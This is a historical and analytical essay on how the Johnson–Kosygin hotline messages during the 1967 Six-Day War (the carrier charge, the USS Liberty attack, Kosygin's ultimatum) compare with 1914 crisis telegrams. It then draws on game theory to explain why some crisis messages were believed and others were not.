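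The charge, which Johnson called "obviously invented", may have begun as a mistake. On the morning of 5 June King Hussein of Jordan told foreign ambassadors that his radar had picked up sixteen aircraft arriving at an Israeli airfield from two aircraft carriers off the coast. American officials suggested that the radar might have detected returning Israeli bombers. On 6 June Cairo radio claimed that Hussein had given Nasser evidence of American involvement, which Hussein denied. The American embassy heard that the report had come from the Egyptian general commanding the Jordanian army.

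Johnson expected Kosygin to rely on what the Soviets already knew rather than take his word. He wrote, "Since you know where our carriers are, I hope you can put Cairo right". Soviet ships had been following the two American carriers in the Mediterranean since 2 June. After questioning all the pilots who had flown, the commander of the American fleet reported that the carriers had been more than 400 miles from Israel and the Sinai on 5 June, and that none of their aircraft had come within 240 miles of either.

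This message was checkable, meaning that the receiver could test its truth independently. According to Simon and Simon, who rely here on Ginor and Remez, the Soviet government asked its ships whether American aircraft had taken part in the fighting against Egypt. The crews said no, and the Soviet media dropped the charge. Kosygin had apparently never believed it, so the check probably mattered more to other officials and to the people who wrote the news.

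Johnson's use of the hotline may have helped, but other American officials had already made the same point. Diplomats had complained in Moscow, and Kuznetsov had replied only that not everything in the newspaper *Izvestia* was official policy. At 9.05 a.m., more than an hour before Johnson's message went out, Rusk told reporters that the Egyptians and "some of their friends" knew where the carriers were. Anyone in Moscow who followed the American news could have understood what he meant. Simon and Simon think officials there took the complaint more seriously because it came from the president over the hotline. That is plausible, but they do not show that his message, rather than Rusk's statement, prompted the enquiry.

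Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the ships had reported. He may have wanted to keep a small bargaining advantage, or to avoid contradicting Nasser while Egypt was losing the war. As a result, the Americans kept denying the charge at the United Nations and in Moscow, and Johnson raised it again on 7 June. The intelligence report that Rostow sent him on 8 June seems to have been somewhat reassuring. Much of it is still secret, but it mentioned that the Soviets were watching American and British forces closely and that those countries' aircraft had not taken part.

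### The exchange of 7 June

The fighting had not stopped by the morning of 7 June. Kosygin wrote that Israel was ignoring the Security Council and that he had proposed another meeting. Johnson agreed at once. He told Kosygin that the Israeli foreign minister had said Israel would accept the ceasefire but did not know how the Arab governments would respond. He added that the Arab ambassadors, with the possible exception of Jordan's, had said nothing.

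Johnson was being cautious about Jordan. Its government had formally accepted the ceasefire early that morning, but the American ambassador there reported that Israeli forces were still attacking Jordanian troops. The ambassador wanted Johnson to telephone Eshkol to get the fighting stopped. A White House official drafted a message to Eshkol, but Walt Rostow apparently never passed it on to Johnson.

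Kosygin and Johnson both wanted the Council to meet, but their ambassadors did not work together when it did. Fedorenko broke with custom by introducing a resolution that set a deadline for the ceasefire without first consulting Goldberg. The Americans protested, and he apologized the next day.

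## The hotline on 8 and 10 June 1967: an accident and a threat

On the morning of 8 June Kosygin wrote to Johnson that a ceasefire was no longer enough and that Israel must also withdraw. Soviet operators sent his message at 9.48, Washington time, and it took 27 minutes to arrive, longer than any earlier hotline message of the war. By then American officials were dealing with an attack by unidentified forces on one of their ships off the Sinai coast, and aircraft from two carriers were flying towards the ship.

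### The attack on the Liberty

The Liberty was a lightly armed ship that collected electronic intelligence. According to the U.S. Naval Institute, it was 14 miles off the Egyptian town of El Arish when Israeli aircraft attacked it at 2.03 p.m. local time, or 8.03 a.m. in Washington. Israeli torpedo boats followed, and a torpedo hit the ship at about 8.30 a.m. Washington time. Thirty-four of the crew died.

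The ship should have been much further out. At 9.10 the previous evening, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff had sent an order for it to stay 100 miles from the coasts of the countries at war, and the fleet repeated the order at 5.17 a.m. Neither message had reached the ship nearly eleven hours after the first was sent, although Johnson could send a text to Kosygin in a few minutes.

At first, nobody in Washington knew who had attacked the Liberty. Vice Admiral William Martin, who commanded the American Sixth Fleet in the Mediterranean, had his carriers south of Crete, nearly 500 nautical miles from the ship. He ordered each carrier to launch four attack aircraft with fighter cover. In *Telegram From the Commander of the Sixth Fleet (Martin)* (1967), he told the carriers that the pilots could use force "including destruction", but only to protect the Liberty, and that they must not chase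 anyone towards land. He also warned that the ship was on the edge of Egyptian waters.

Most of the times below come from *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, the State Department's official collection, which also includes the hotline messages. All are in Washington time.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 8.03 a.m. | Israeli aircraft attack the Liberty. |
| 9.11 a.m. | The Pentagon hears of the attack by telephone. |
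| 9.39 a.m. | Martin authorizes his pilots to use force. |
| About 9.45 a.m. | The carriers launch their aircraft (Martin's estimate). |
| 10.15 a.m. | A State Department official telephones the Soviet embassy. |
| 10.40 a.m. | Martin recalls the aircraft. |
| 10.45 a.m. | Israel's admission that it attacked by mistake reaches the Pentagon. |
| 11.17 a.m. | Johnson's message leaves Washington. It reaches Moscow at 11.24. |
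| 12.20 p.m. | Kosygin's reply leaves Moscow. It reaches Washington at 12.23. |
| 3.58 p.m. | Johnson thanks Kosygin. |

Johnson wrote to Kosygin that Israeli forces had apparently torpedoed the Liberty in error and that the carrier Saratoga was sending aircraft to the scene. He said that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft" and that he hoped Kosygin would make sure the "proper parties" were told. He meant the Egyptians, who had broken off relations with the United States two days before.

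This was not quite accurate. The aircraft came from two carriers, and Martin had sent them to defend the ship, by force if necessary. Johnson's main point was still true, because they were not going to join the war on Israel's side. But if the attack had still been going on when they arrived, they would have fired on the attackers, and his assurance would have looked like a lie.

Johnson's message was also out of date when it left Washington at 11.17. Martin had expected the aircraft to reach the Liberty at about 11.15, but he had called them back at 10.40. He had probably just heard from the American naval attaché in Tel Aviv, who sent Israel's apology to the fleet as well as to Washington. The Michigan Daily (1967) printed an Associated Press report the next day that the jets had turned back when the apology arrived. The State Department knew of the recall by 11.25 and asked the embassy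 in Moscow to tell the Soviet Foreign Ministry. Johnson did not mention the recall in his next hotline message, at 12.01, which answered Kosygin's demand for withdrawal.

### What Moscow might have thought

The crews of the Soviet ships following the carriers could report that armed aircraft had taken off from both and were flying towards the Egyptian coast, but not why. Egypt was already accusing the United States of sending carrier aircraft into the war, a charge American diplomats were still denying in a letter to the United Nations on 9 June. The Soviet crews' earlier reports had contradicted that charge, but their new ones would have seemed to confirm it. Without Johnson's message, Kosygin and his colleagues might have concluded that the Americans were entering the war on Israel's side. If they had heard about the Liberty but not about Israel's apology, they might have expected the Americans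 to attack Egypt in revenge.

According to the Jewish Virtual Library, the American embassy in Tel Aviv advised Washington to avoid publicity because the ship's closeness to the fighting "could feed Arab suspicions" of collusion with Israel.

Any misunderstanding would probably have been short. The aircraft turned back less than an hour after take-off, and the Soviet crews who saw them leave could have seen them return. Foy Kohler, a senior State Department official, also gave the same explanation by telephone. At 10.15 he told the Soviet chargé d'affaires, Yuri Chernyakov, that the aircraft were only going to investigate, and at eleven he rang again to say that the attackers had been Israeli.

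Simon and Simon find that Kosygin first learned of the incident from the hotline, although Johnson's message reached Moscow more than an hour after Kohler's first call. Chernyakov had to send his report through the embassy's own communications, which were too slow to reach Moscow first. So the hotline saved time, though nobody knows how much.

Kosygin replied 56 minutes after Johnson's message arrived. He called the vessel a "Liberty Type Ship", so Kohler rang Chernyakov to explain that Liberty was its name. Kosygin also said he had passed the message to President Nasser immediately, which was more helpful than his silence about the carriers on 6 June. It had little visible effect in Cairo, however. Nasser publicly repeated the charge of American and British participation the next day.

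The Americans were delighted with the exchange. Walt Rostow told Johnson that they had created the link partly "to avoid misinterpretation of military moves and incidents during an intense crisis". Thompson told Davis the following year that it had been a very successful use of the line and had made a big impression on the Russians. But Israel's quick admission did more than the hotline to reduce the danger that morning, because it probably brought the aircraft back. At noon Rusk, though furious about the attack, told the Israeli ambassador, Avraham Harman, that the speed of the notification might in itself have prevented very serious consequences.

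### Kosygin's ultimatum

Neither leader used the hotline on 9 June, although Israel began its ground attack on the Golan Heights that day. Rusk told senators that there was fighting on the Syrian frontier but "we do not have the facts in detail", according to the Jewish Virtual Library's *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions* (1967). The Soviet Union and its allies announced from Moscow that they would do "everything necessary" to help the Arab states if Israel did not stop and withdraw. Gideon Rafael, an Israeli diplomat at the United Nations, told an American colleague that the Soviets seemed to want statements on the record before taking some action.

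CIA analysts were calmer. They wrote that day, in a paper Johnson saw, that the Soviet leaders had probably not been hurt badly enough to give up "their normal caution in international affairs". On the morning of 10 June the Soviet government broke off diplomatic relations with Israel, and about two hours later Kosygin sent Johnson a message that did not sound cautious.

| Sent | From | What he wrote | Minutes to arrive |
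|---|---|---|---|
| 8.48 a.m. | Kosygin | If the fighting does not stop in the next few hours, we will act on our own, and this may lead to a clash with you. | 4 |
| 9.39 a.m. | Johnson | We have pressed Israel, and Israel believes the firing has stopped. Please appeal to Syria. | not recorded |
| 9.44 a.m. | Kosygin | Your information is wrong. Israel is attacking towards Damascus. | 8 |
| 10.58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel assures us that it is not advancing on Damascus. Have you used your influence with the Syrians? | not recorded |
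| 11.31 a.m. | Kosygin | We have just contacted Damascus. There is still fighting near Quneitra. Let us stay in touch. | 3 |
| 11.58 a.m. | Johnson | The fighting now seems to be ending. | 1 |

Kosygin's message of 8.48 was an ultimatum. He wrote that a "very crucial moment" had arrived, and that unless military action stopped within hours, his government would have to take an "independent decision". That decision might bring the two countries into "a clash, which will lead to a grave catastrophe". He wanted Johnson to demand that Israel stop unconditionally. The Soviet government would also warn Israel that if it did not stop, the Soviet Union would take the necessary actions, "including military".

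Kosygin did not say what the independent decision would be, and he did not mention Syria. He ended by asking for Johnson's views, which is unusual in an ultimatum and gave Johnson an easy way to reply without accepting or rejecting the demand.

### In the Situation Room

Johnson and his advisers met in the White House Situation Room from 8.57 until 11.55. Two of those present, CIA director Richard Helms and Thompson, described the meeting in the autumn of 1968, so the details depend on memories more than a year old. Saunders recorded Helms's account in *Memorandum for the Record*, and Davis recorded Thompson's.

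Thompson checked the Russian text and confirmed that Kosygin had written "including military". Johnson ate his breakfast in the room, and Helms said that for the first couple of hours people spoke in the lowest voices he had ever heard at a meeting of that kind.

The advisers spent most of their time trying to find out what was happening in Syria. The United States no longer had a working embassy in Damascus, so Helms tried to reach friendly governments that did. Most people in the room suspected Kosygin was right that the Israelis were still advancing. Thompson was struck by how much more the Soviets seemed to care about Syria than about Egypt. He wondered whether they suspected the Americans of wanting to bring down the Syrian government.

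They also discussed whether Kosygin meant to send forces or was testing the Americans. If Johnson answered too politely, he might seem to be backing down under a threat, but he accepted this risk. His reply of 9.39 began "I have your message". Neither that reply nor the next two mentioned Soviet military action. Instead, Johnson told Kosygin what the American government had done. Rusk had sent an urgent message to Israel the night before, and at about 3 a.m. the Israelis had promised a ceasefire. At 7.45 the American ambassador in Israel, Walworth Barbour, had reported that the Israelis believed the firing had stopped.

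Kosygin's operators began sending his next message five minutes after Johnson's had gone out. Kosygin said he had "constant and uninterrupted communications with Damascus" and that Israel was attacking with aircraft, artillery and tanks. But he dropped the threat. He asked Johnson to use "all your possibilities" to stop the fighting, and did not say what would happen if Johnson failed.

Johnson had passed on Israel's word without being able to check it, and Kosygin had contradicted it. The under secretary of state, Nicholas Katzenbach, had left the Situation Room to put pressure on the Israelis. At ten o'clock he asked Harman whether the report of a ceasefire was correct. "It had better be or our credibility with the Russians would suffer", he said. Harman insisted that Israel was only occupying high ground from which the Syrians had shelled its villages, and did not intend to go to Damascus.

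Johnson took almost an hour to answer Kosygin's message of 9.44. In that time, Katzenbach got Harman's assurance. The advisers also learned from a televised session of the Security Council that Israel had told General Odd Bull, the head of the United Nations observers, that it would accept whatever ceasefire arrangements his representative suggested. McGeorge Bundy drafted a paragraph about this for Johnson's message of 10.58. Kosygin's own diplomats were in the session and could confirm what Israel had said.

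In the same message Johnson asked Kosygin to confirm that he had used his influence with the Syrians. Some of Johnson's advisers doubted that Kosygin had. In his next message Kosygin wrote that on his instructions "we have just communicated with Damascus", and reported what the Syrians had said about the fighting. He did not say that he had asked them to stop firing, so the message was not quite the assurance Johnson wanted, although Simon and Simon treat it as one.

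The Syrians' report was still useful, because it was less alarming than what Kosygin had told Johnson earlier. They placed the fighting near Quneitra, the main town on the Golan Heights, about 40 miles from Damascus. When Kosygin checked for Johnson, he may have learned that the Israelis were not about to take the Syrian capital. He then discussed the next step, an Israeli withdrawal, as if the war might end that day.

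### The Sixth Fleet turns east

At some point Johnson left the room briefly, and McNamara asked the others whether they should turn the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Thompson and Helms agreed. Helms pointed out that Soviet submarines were watching the fleet and would report immediately that it had stopped circling and was heading east. When Johnson returned he said, "Yes, go ahead and do it", and McNamara gave the order over a secure telephone.

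Johnson wrote in his memoirs that he had reduced the fleet's minimum distance from the Syrian coast from 100 miles to 50. But the written order, which the Joint Chiefs sent at 11.22 to confirm McNamara's instructions, directed the carrier groups to steam "at moderate speed" towards a point at 33° north and 33° east, and not to operate further east or south without permission. That point is about 100 nautical miles west of Haifa and about 180 from the nearest part of the Syrian coast. No ship that kept to these limits could have come within 100 miles of Syria. The Joint Chiefs later applied the same limits to the fleet's aircraft.

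The Joint Chiefs described the move as "precautionary only" and told commanders not to give reporters the reason. Helms clearly saw it as a signal to Moscow. It would have helped with the problem worrying Johnson's advisers, because Johnson could write politely while the Soviets saw that the Americans were not backing away.

But there is no good evidence that the signal influenced Kosygin. He never mentioned the fleet, and he had already dropped his threat by 9.44. His message of 11.31 left Moscow nine minutes after the written order went out. McNamara had telephoned earlier, though nobody recorded when. Before Kosygin could know about the signal, the carriers had to turn, a submarine had to notice and report it, and somebody in Moscow had to tell him. He may well have learned about it only after the exchange was over.

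### Was Israel stopping anyway?

The Americans had started to press Israel long before Kosygin's ultimatum. On the evening of 9 June Johnson complained to his advisers about the Israeli prime minister: "I had a firm commitment from Eshkol & he blew it". At 9.32 p.m. Rusk sent Barbour a personal message for the Israeli foreign minister, Abba Eban. Rusk warned that Israel's position at the United Nations was quickly getting worse, and that the country had to show "by actions on the ground" that it meant to stop.

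Barbour delivered this at 6.45 a.m. in Israel, eight hours before Kosygin's ultimatum reached Washington. Eban told him that Israel hoped to achieve a ceasefire in the next few hours. He said Israeli forces were attacking Syrian guns that were too well protected for aircraft to destroy, and that they would not go on to Damascus.

That evening Barbour explained to Washington why the Israelis had stopped. Before he received the State Department's account of Katzenbach's talk with Harman, the Israelis had decided that they needed an effective ceasefire, whatever the military situation, and had called in General Bull. Barbour thought their main reasons were their worsening position in the Security Council, the Americans' obvious anxiety, and the wish to get out of Syria before they became overextended. The Soviet decision to break off relations had worried them less than he thought it should.

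So Kosygin's ultimatum probably did not cause the ceasefire. Fear of the Soviet Union may still have contributed, because Barbour had been warning the Israelis about the Soviets since his early meeting with Eban. The Israelis heard about the danger mainly from the Americans, before Kosygin used the hotline.

Kosygin's ultimatum made the Americans press Israel harder on the morning of 10 June, which may have shortened the fighting by some hours. Israel's leaders had promised to stop but had kept advancing. Barbour wrote that they had "played for time" to a "hair raising proximity to brink" to secure better positions for protecting their border settlements. The ultimatum also removed any temptation in Washington to let the Israelis continue. Thompson recalled that some senior officials wondered afterwards whether they should have let Israel take Damascus, but said that nobody had suggested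 it in the Situation Room.

### Did the hotline prevent a clash?

Johnson and Kosygin met at Glassboro, New Jersey, from 23 to 25 June and mentioned the hotline several times. Johnson praised Kosygin for making the first contact and said that as a result they had "managed to alleviate the situation". When Johnson suggested annual summits, Kosygin replied that he could use the hotline whenever he wanted to talk.

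These compliments are not strong evidence. The two men had little else to be pleased about, because they mostly argued about the Middle East. Rusk, in *Senate Foreign Relations Committee Sessions*, told senators that the subject had taken up about 80 per cent of Johnson's time with Kosygin, who would not talk seriously about other issues until they had settled Israeli withdrawal. Simon and Simon think Kosygin's answer about summits shows that he did not consider the hotline a special channel for emergencies. But Kosygin may just have wanted a polite way to refuse.

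Simon and Simon are much less impressed by the hotline than the two leaders were. They call the ultimatum reckless, whether or not Kosygin meant it, because it made an accidental confrontation more likely. In their view, the crisis ended well mainly because the Americans stayed calm. Thompson drew much the same lesson, telling Davis it had been important for the president to "keep his cool".

Simon and Simon are right that Johnson could easily have made things worse. If he had answered with a threat, Kosygin would have found it harder to drop his own. They also point out that the Americans made no counter-threat, which is true of the messages but less true of the fleet. However, they give Kosygin too little credit for retreating so quickly. Within an hour he had turned a demand with a deadline into a request for help, although Johnson had given him only information that Kosygin thought was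 false.

Without the hotline, the morning might have been less tense. The fighting was ending by noon, about three hours after Kosygin's ultimatum arrived. If he had sent it through an embassy, Johnson might have read it when the war was almost over. But if the Soviet leaders were about to act, an embassy could hardly have delivered Johnson's assurances in time to stop them. How much the hotline achieved on 10 June therefore depends largely on whether they were serious.

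Arkady Shevchenko, a Soviet diplomat in New York, told an American colleague that morning that if the fighting continued, the Soviet Union might go beyond sanctions to military measures. He later said that it would have to respond if Israel took Damascus. The Americans took him to mean some kind of military aid to Syria. He seemed to them anxious to avoid a confrontation, and not to be threatening them. Another Soviet citizen, who worked for the United Nations, said he thought the situation was more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, because people whom neither superpower fully controlled could drag both of them in.

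If Shevchenko was describing his government's real position, a clash was unlikely as long as the Israelis stayed on the Golan Heights. Knowing this would have been very useful to Johnson, whose advisers were trying to work out what Kosygin meant. But the American mission did not send its report of the conversations until 2.16 p.m., and the State Department received it at 3.41, almost four hours after the last hotline message.

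Soviet officials were just as unsure about the Americans. After Kosygin sent his ultimatum, the KGB officer Boris Sedov was told to ask Raymond Garthoff of the State Department informally how the United States would react if the Soviet Union intervened. Sedov had delivered a warning to Garthoff in May. They had lunch on 10 June, but by then the exchange between Kosygin and Johnson was over, so nothing they learned could affect it.

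Sedov's instructions suggest that the Soviet leaders had not firmly decided to intervene, since they were still trying to find out what the consequences would be for them. Simon and Simon say that the leaders had argued intensely about how to defend Syria. They also see the lunch as a warning that leaders who can exchange messages by hotline in minutes may make decisions before they get the information they need from slower sources. If the talks had gone badly that morning, Sedov's report on American resolve would have come too late to restrain anyone in Moscow.

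The risk is real, but the hotline only partly caused it. Kosygin chose to threaten military action before having Sedov ask about the consequences, and to give Johnson only a few hours. He could have sent Sedov to see Garthoff on 9 June, when the Israelis had just attacked Syria and neither side used the hotline.

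## Why some messages changed decisions and others did not

Some messages in these two crises stopped or started large movements of troops, while others, just as sincere, did nothing. Five questions explain most of the difference:

- Did the message arrive in time, before the receiver had made up his mind?
- Could the sender carry out what he promised?
- Could the receiver check it?
- Were the people whose choices mattered on the line?
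- Did both sides want to avoid war more than they wanted their aims?

The table applies these tests to seven messages. Several of the answers are judgements on which historians could reasonably differ.

| Message | In time? | Could the sender deliver? | Could the receiver check it? | Right people on the line? | Both put peace first? | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaiser's telegram, evening of 29 July 1914 | Just | No, it depended on Vienna | No | Not Vienna | Doubtful | Delayed Russian general mobilization by about 20 hours |
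| Grey's warning, 29 July 1914 | Too late to stop the attack on Serbia | Unclear, the cabinet was divided | No | Berlin, but not Vienna | No | Made Bethmann press Vienna for most of a day |
| Tsar's solemn word, 31 July 1914 | No | Perhaps | No | Not the German generals | No | None |
| Johnson on the carriers, 6 June 1967 | Yes | Nothing promised | Yes | Yes | Yes | May have prompted a Soviet enquiry |
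| Kosygin's request for withdrawal, evening of 6 June 1967 | No, about an hour late | Yes | Nothing to check | Yes | Yes | None |
| Johnson on the Liberty, 8 June 1967 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Probably prevented a short misunderstanding |
| Kosygin's ultimatum, 10 June 1967 | Yes | Unclear | No | Washington, but not Israel | Probably | Made the Americans press Israel harder |

The Kaiser's telegram of 29 July fails most of these tests, yet it had the most dramatic effect of the seven messages. The Tsar was already looking for a reason to wait, but he gave way the next afternoon when no Austrian concessions had come. Such a message can still change a decision, but the change is unlikely to last.

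### Timing, and who was on the line

A message's effect depended on whether it came before the decision, which a fast line between two leaders does not guarantee. Kosygin's request for an Israeli withdrawal came too late even though it took only three minutes, whereas the Kaiser's telegram took about two hours and arrived just in time.

Simon and Simon conclude that a hotline loses much of its value if the rest of a government communicates more slowly. They think the problem is worst in political systems like the Soviet one, which gave officials little reason to act on their own initiative while waiting for instructions. They also consider the hotline a poor tool for negotiating. Heads of government bargain clumsily in writing, and if they used voice or video instead, they would be more likely to misunderstand each other and less able to deny what they had said. They therefore think leaders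 still need a second, less prominent channel for bargaining, such as the talks between Goldberg and Fedorenko in New York.

In 1914 the two emperors were telegraphing about a war that Austria-Hungary had started and only Austria-Hungary could stop. Israel, Egypt and Syria were not on the hotline in 1967 either, and it helped Johnson and Kosygin only a little in ending the war in the Middle East, because that required Israel to stop. But the two leaders also wanted to keep their own forces from fighting each other, and they could do that without anyone else's agreement because between them they commanded all the ships and aircraft involved.

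According to Simon and Simon, excluding allies from a direct line has a drawback, because two great powers can settle matters that concern their allies before the allies have had a say. Berchtold could have objected on the same grounds in 1914 if the Kaiser and the Tsar had agreed on terms for Serbia.

### Promises about the future

When Johnson told Kosygin where the American carriers were, his statement was already true or false, but whether a promise is kept depends on what the sender will later want and be able to do. In their survey of laboratory experiments on communication, Blume, Lai and Lim likewise separate messages that share private information from promises, threats and statements of intent.

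Because Johnson's aircraft were under his command, he could promise that they would not join the war. The Kaiser could offer to mediate but could not promise that Austria-Hungary would stop. Grey could not be sure that his cabinet would honour the offer he made to Germany on 31 July.

The Tsar's promise that his troops would take no provocative action was harder to rely on, even though he commanded them and probably meant what he said. If the talks had failed, he would have had a fully mobilized army and a good reason to use it. The political scientist James Fearon calls this a commitment problem. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), he explains that two governments may both prefer a bargain to a war and still fail to reach one, because one of them would later gain by breaking it and no higher authority could prevent that.

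Berchtold rejected the halt in Belgrade partly because of a similar worry about Serbia. Even if the Serbian government had sent him sincere assurances by the fastest route, he would have had no way to hold a future government to them.

### Costless messages

Commitment problems are one of Fearon's two main explanations of how rational governments can end up at war. The other is that each government knows things about its own strength and determination that its opponent does not, and has reasons to lie about them.

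He begins with two opponents who must divide $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight, with an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is then worth $30 to each of them (half of $100, minus $20), so both would be better off with any split that gives each more than $30. More generally, suppose that government A would win a war with probability *p*, and that war would cost the two governments *c*A and *c*B, measured as shares of what they are fighting over. If neither likes nor dislikes risk for its own sake, both will prefer any settlement that gives A a share between

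*p* − *c*A and *p* + *c*B.

Both sides always lose something in a war, so as long as governments can divide what is in dispute, there is always a range of settlements that both prefer to fighting. Fearon asks why governments sometimes fail to reach one, and in particular why German leaders in 1914 did not just ask the British and the Russians what they would do if Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia.

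His answer is that they could not have trusted the replies. In his model, B can first say anything it likes about what it would fight for. A then decides how much to seize, and B chooses whether to fight. If A believed B's announcements and seized less when B sounded determined, every B would sound determined, including one that had no intention of fighting. A would soon learn to ignore what B said, and the risk of war would be the same as if B had said nothing.

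B's announcement is what game theorists call "cheap talk", a statement that an honest and a dishonest sender could make equally easily. Fearon finds several examples in July 1914. On 21 July Sazonov told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. He was telling the truth, but three days earlier Jagow had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning made little impression in Berlin. Bethmann told his assistant he was worried that Britain and France might think Germany was bluffing when it said that mobilization meant war, and might answer with a bluff of their own. He also avoided asking directly what Britain would do, because he did not want to reveal how strongly Germany was backing Austria-Hungary.

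Fearon treats each government as a single decision-maker, which fits 1914 badly. When Bethmann and Moltke sent contradictory advice to Vienna, Berchtold struggled to tell which of them spoke for Germany, and whether either man was lying was hardly an issue.

Messages can still be useful when bluffing carries no penalty. Fearon's result depends on B wanting A to believe the same thing whether or not B would fight. Crawford and Sobel had already shown, in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), that when a sender and a receiver want similar but not identical things, the sender can convey something true but vague. The message can be more precise when their interests are closer.

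Some invented numbers show why. Suppose an ally knows how serious a danger is on a scale from 0 to 1, with every level equally likely. The receiver wants to match the response to the danger, while the ally always wants a response 0.1 higher. If the receiver believed exact figures, the ally would add 0.1 to each, so the receiver cannot trust them. But the ally can honestly say "below 0.3" or "above 0.3", and the receiver will then choose the middle of that range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the ally wants a response of 0.4, which is halfway between the two, so it has no preference. Below 0.3 the ally prefers the lower response, and above 0.3 the higher one, so it has no reason to lie. If the ally wanted a response 0.25 higher or more, no such dividing line would exist and the receiver would learn nothing.

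Economists have tested the theory in the laboratory. The experiments in *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2009) confirmed that senders convey less information as their interests diverge from the receiver's. But the volunteers were consistently more truthful than the theory predicts.

When people's interests match completely, they can tell each other the truth. *Cheap Talk*, a set of Columbia University lecture slides, gives the example of a group deciding whether to go on a hunt that will fail unless everyone joins in. Each person first says yes or no, and nobody gains by lying, so the answers are worth believing. But there is a second stable outcome, in which everyone expects the answers to be meaningless and so ignores them.

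On 8 June 1967, neither Johnson nor Kosygin wanted a clash over the USS Liberty, and each was ready to believe the other. By 30 July 1914, the Germans had stopped believing Russian assurances, partly because Russian officers had just given false ones on their word of honour.

### Checkable messages

A message is much more useful if the receiver can test it. In another example with invented numbers, a government sees foreign military aircraft flying towards the coast of a friendly country and estimates a 30 per cent chance that they are hostile. It then receives a message from the government that sent the aircraft, saying "this is a rescue".

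If the receiver cannot check the message, a hostile sender and an innocent one would both send it, so the receiver's estimate of the chance of hostile intent stays at 30 per cent.

Now suppose the receiver can check, for instance because it has ships nearby. An innocent sender would still always send the message. A hostile one would be afraid of being caught and would risk it only one time in five. There are now two ways in which the message could have arrived:

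- The sender is hostile and took the risk: 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.06.
- The sender is innocent: 0.70 × 1 = 0.70.

The total chance of receiving the message is 0.76, which includes a 0.06 chance of receiving it from a hostile sender. Once the message arrives, the chance that the sender is hostile therefore falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 8 per cent, before the receiver's ships have reported anything.

This calculation uses Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. If H means that the sender is hostile, I that it is innocent, and M that the message arrives, then

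P(H | M) = P(M | H) × P(H) / [P(M | H) × P(H) + P(M | I) × P(I)].

P(H | M) is the probability that the sender is hostile given that the message has arrived. The less likely a hostile sender is to send the message compared with an innocent one, the more the message lowers the probability of hostility. If both are equally likely to send it, the probability does not change, however solemn the wording.

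The receiver's earlier suspicions matter too. If the receiver had started out 80 per cent sure that the aircraft were hostile, the same checkable message would have lowered that only to 0.16/0.36, or about 44 per cent. The German generals were about as suspicious by the time the Tsar gave his solemn word, and they could not even check his promise.

Silence can also be evidence, because a government that could easily explain itself and does not will look guilty. If an innocent sender in the 30 per cent example forgets or is too slow to send the message one time in ten, then receiving no message raises the chance of hostile intent to 0.24/0.31, or about 77 per cent.

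Economists have a separate body of theory for statements of this kind. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* traces it to papers by Grossman and Milgrom in 1981, in which senders can withhold information but cannot lie. Chen and Jin's *When Public Signals Backfire* reports a laboratory experiment on how people interpret silence in this situation. Senders disclosed less when public information already made them look good, and receivers then judged their silence less harshly. Similarly, a government that thinks its innocence is obvious may take less trouble to prove it.

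Johnson's message about the carriers is the best real example of a message the recipient could check, because Soviet ships were following the carriers. The Soviets could only partly check his message about the Liberty, because their crews could see the aircraft but not the pilots' orders.

On 29 July 1914, the Russian chief of staff denied any mobilization. That claim could also be checked, and the German attaché had good reason to think it false. His denial then made the Tsar's truthful remark about earlier measures look like a confession.

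Governments often have good reasons not to let an opponent check their claims. Fearon describes the months before Japan attacked Russia in 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and refused to make serious concessions. The Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had excellent intelligence about the Russian forces in the region and knew how much its own army had improved. If the Russians had known this, they might have offered better terms. But they had no reason to believe assurances about the quality of the Japanese army, and Japan could have proved it only by revealing the plans and knowledge on which its chances depended.

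A sender who cannot offer proof can instead take an action that carries a burden or risk. Fearon lists five common methods: building weapons, mobilizing troops, signing alliances, stationing troops abroad, and making public commitments that would be politically embarrassing to break. Under Bayes' rule, these work in the same way as a check, because a bluffing government is less willing to take them on. They can also cause the war they are meant to prevent. Russia's partial mobilization in 1914 was convincing evidence that it was serious about Serbia, which is why it frightened the German generals. In 1967 Johnson sent a safer signal by turning the Sixth Fleet east at moderate speed, since he could turn it back at any time.

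### Can a private threat be believed?

People sometimes take threats sent over a direct channel seriously, even though these messages are usually secret and so don't put the sender's public reputation at stake. Several scholars have explained why such threats can be believable without that risk.

Kurizaki (2007), in *Efficient Secrecy*, points out that the leader who receives a threat also has a public to worry about. A private threat is less believable than a public one, but giving in to it is less humiliating, so it may work just as well. Kosygin's ultimatum of 10 June 1967 fits this quite closely. Because it was private, Johnson could press Israel harder without appearing to obey Moscow, and Kosygin could drop his threat within the hour without anyone outside the two governments noticing.

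A second reason is that a threat can turn the other side into an active enemy. In the model in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy* (Trager 2010), a threatened government can accept or refuse, but it can also look for allies, build up its forces or strike first. A government will not usually risk this over something it cares little about, so even a private threat that requires no sacrifice to send can be informative.

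Bethmann took Grey's warning of 29 July so seriously partly because Grey risked his influence in Berlin by giving it. Grey had no cabinet decision behind him and offered no proof, but he had spent a week trying to keep that influence. Trager's *Diplomacy*, which uses the British government's confidential diplomatic papers, includes risking a breach in relations among the main ways governments show that they are serious.

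Trager's model also implies that a government that has decided to fight may keep quiet about it, even when saying so would prevent the war, because the other side might use the warning to prepare. Germany may have done this on 31 July 1914, when it sent Russia a note without saying that mobilization meant war.

Reputation is a third possibility. *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (Trager 2024) cites Anne Sartori's argument that leaders avoid bluffing because they will need others to believe them in later disputes. Being believed later would have mattered more to Johnson and Kosygin, who expected to keep dealing with each other, than to governments that thought a general war was days away.

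These theories are hard to test. Gill and Spirling note that private diplomacy is by definition difficult to observe, and that nobody can confidently say even which topics governments discuss in secret rather than in public.

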